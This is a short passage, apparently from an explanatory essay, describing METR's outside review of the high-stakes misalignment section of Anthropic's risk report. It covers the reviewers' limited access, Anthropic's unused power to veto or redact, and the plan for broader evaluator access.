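*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf. These outside reviewers had less to work with than the bank's assessor, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. The reviewers expected different terms for future work because Anthropic had since announced broader access for independent evaluators.
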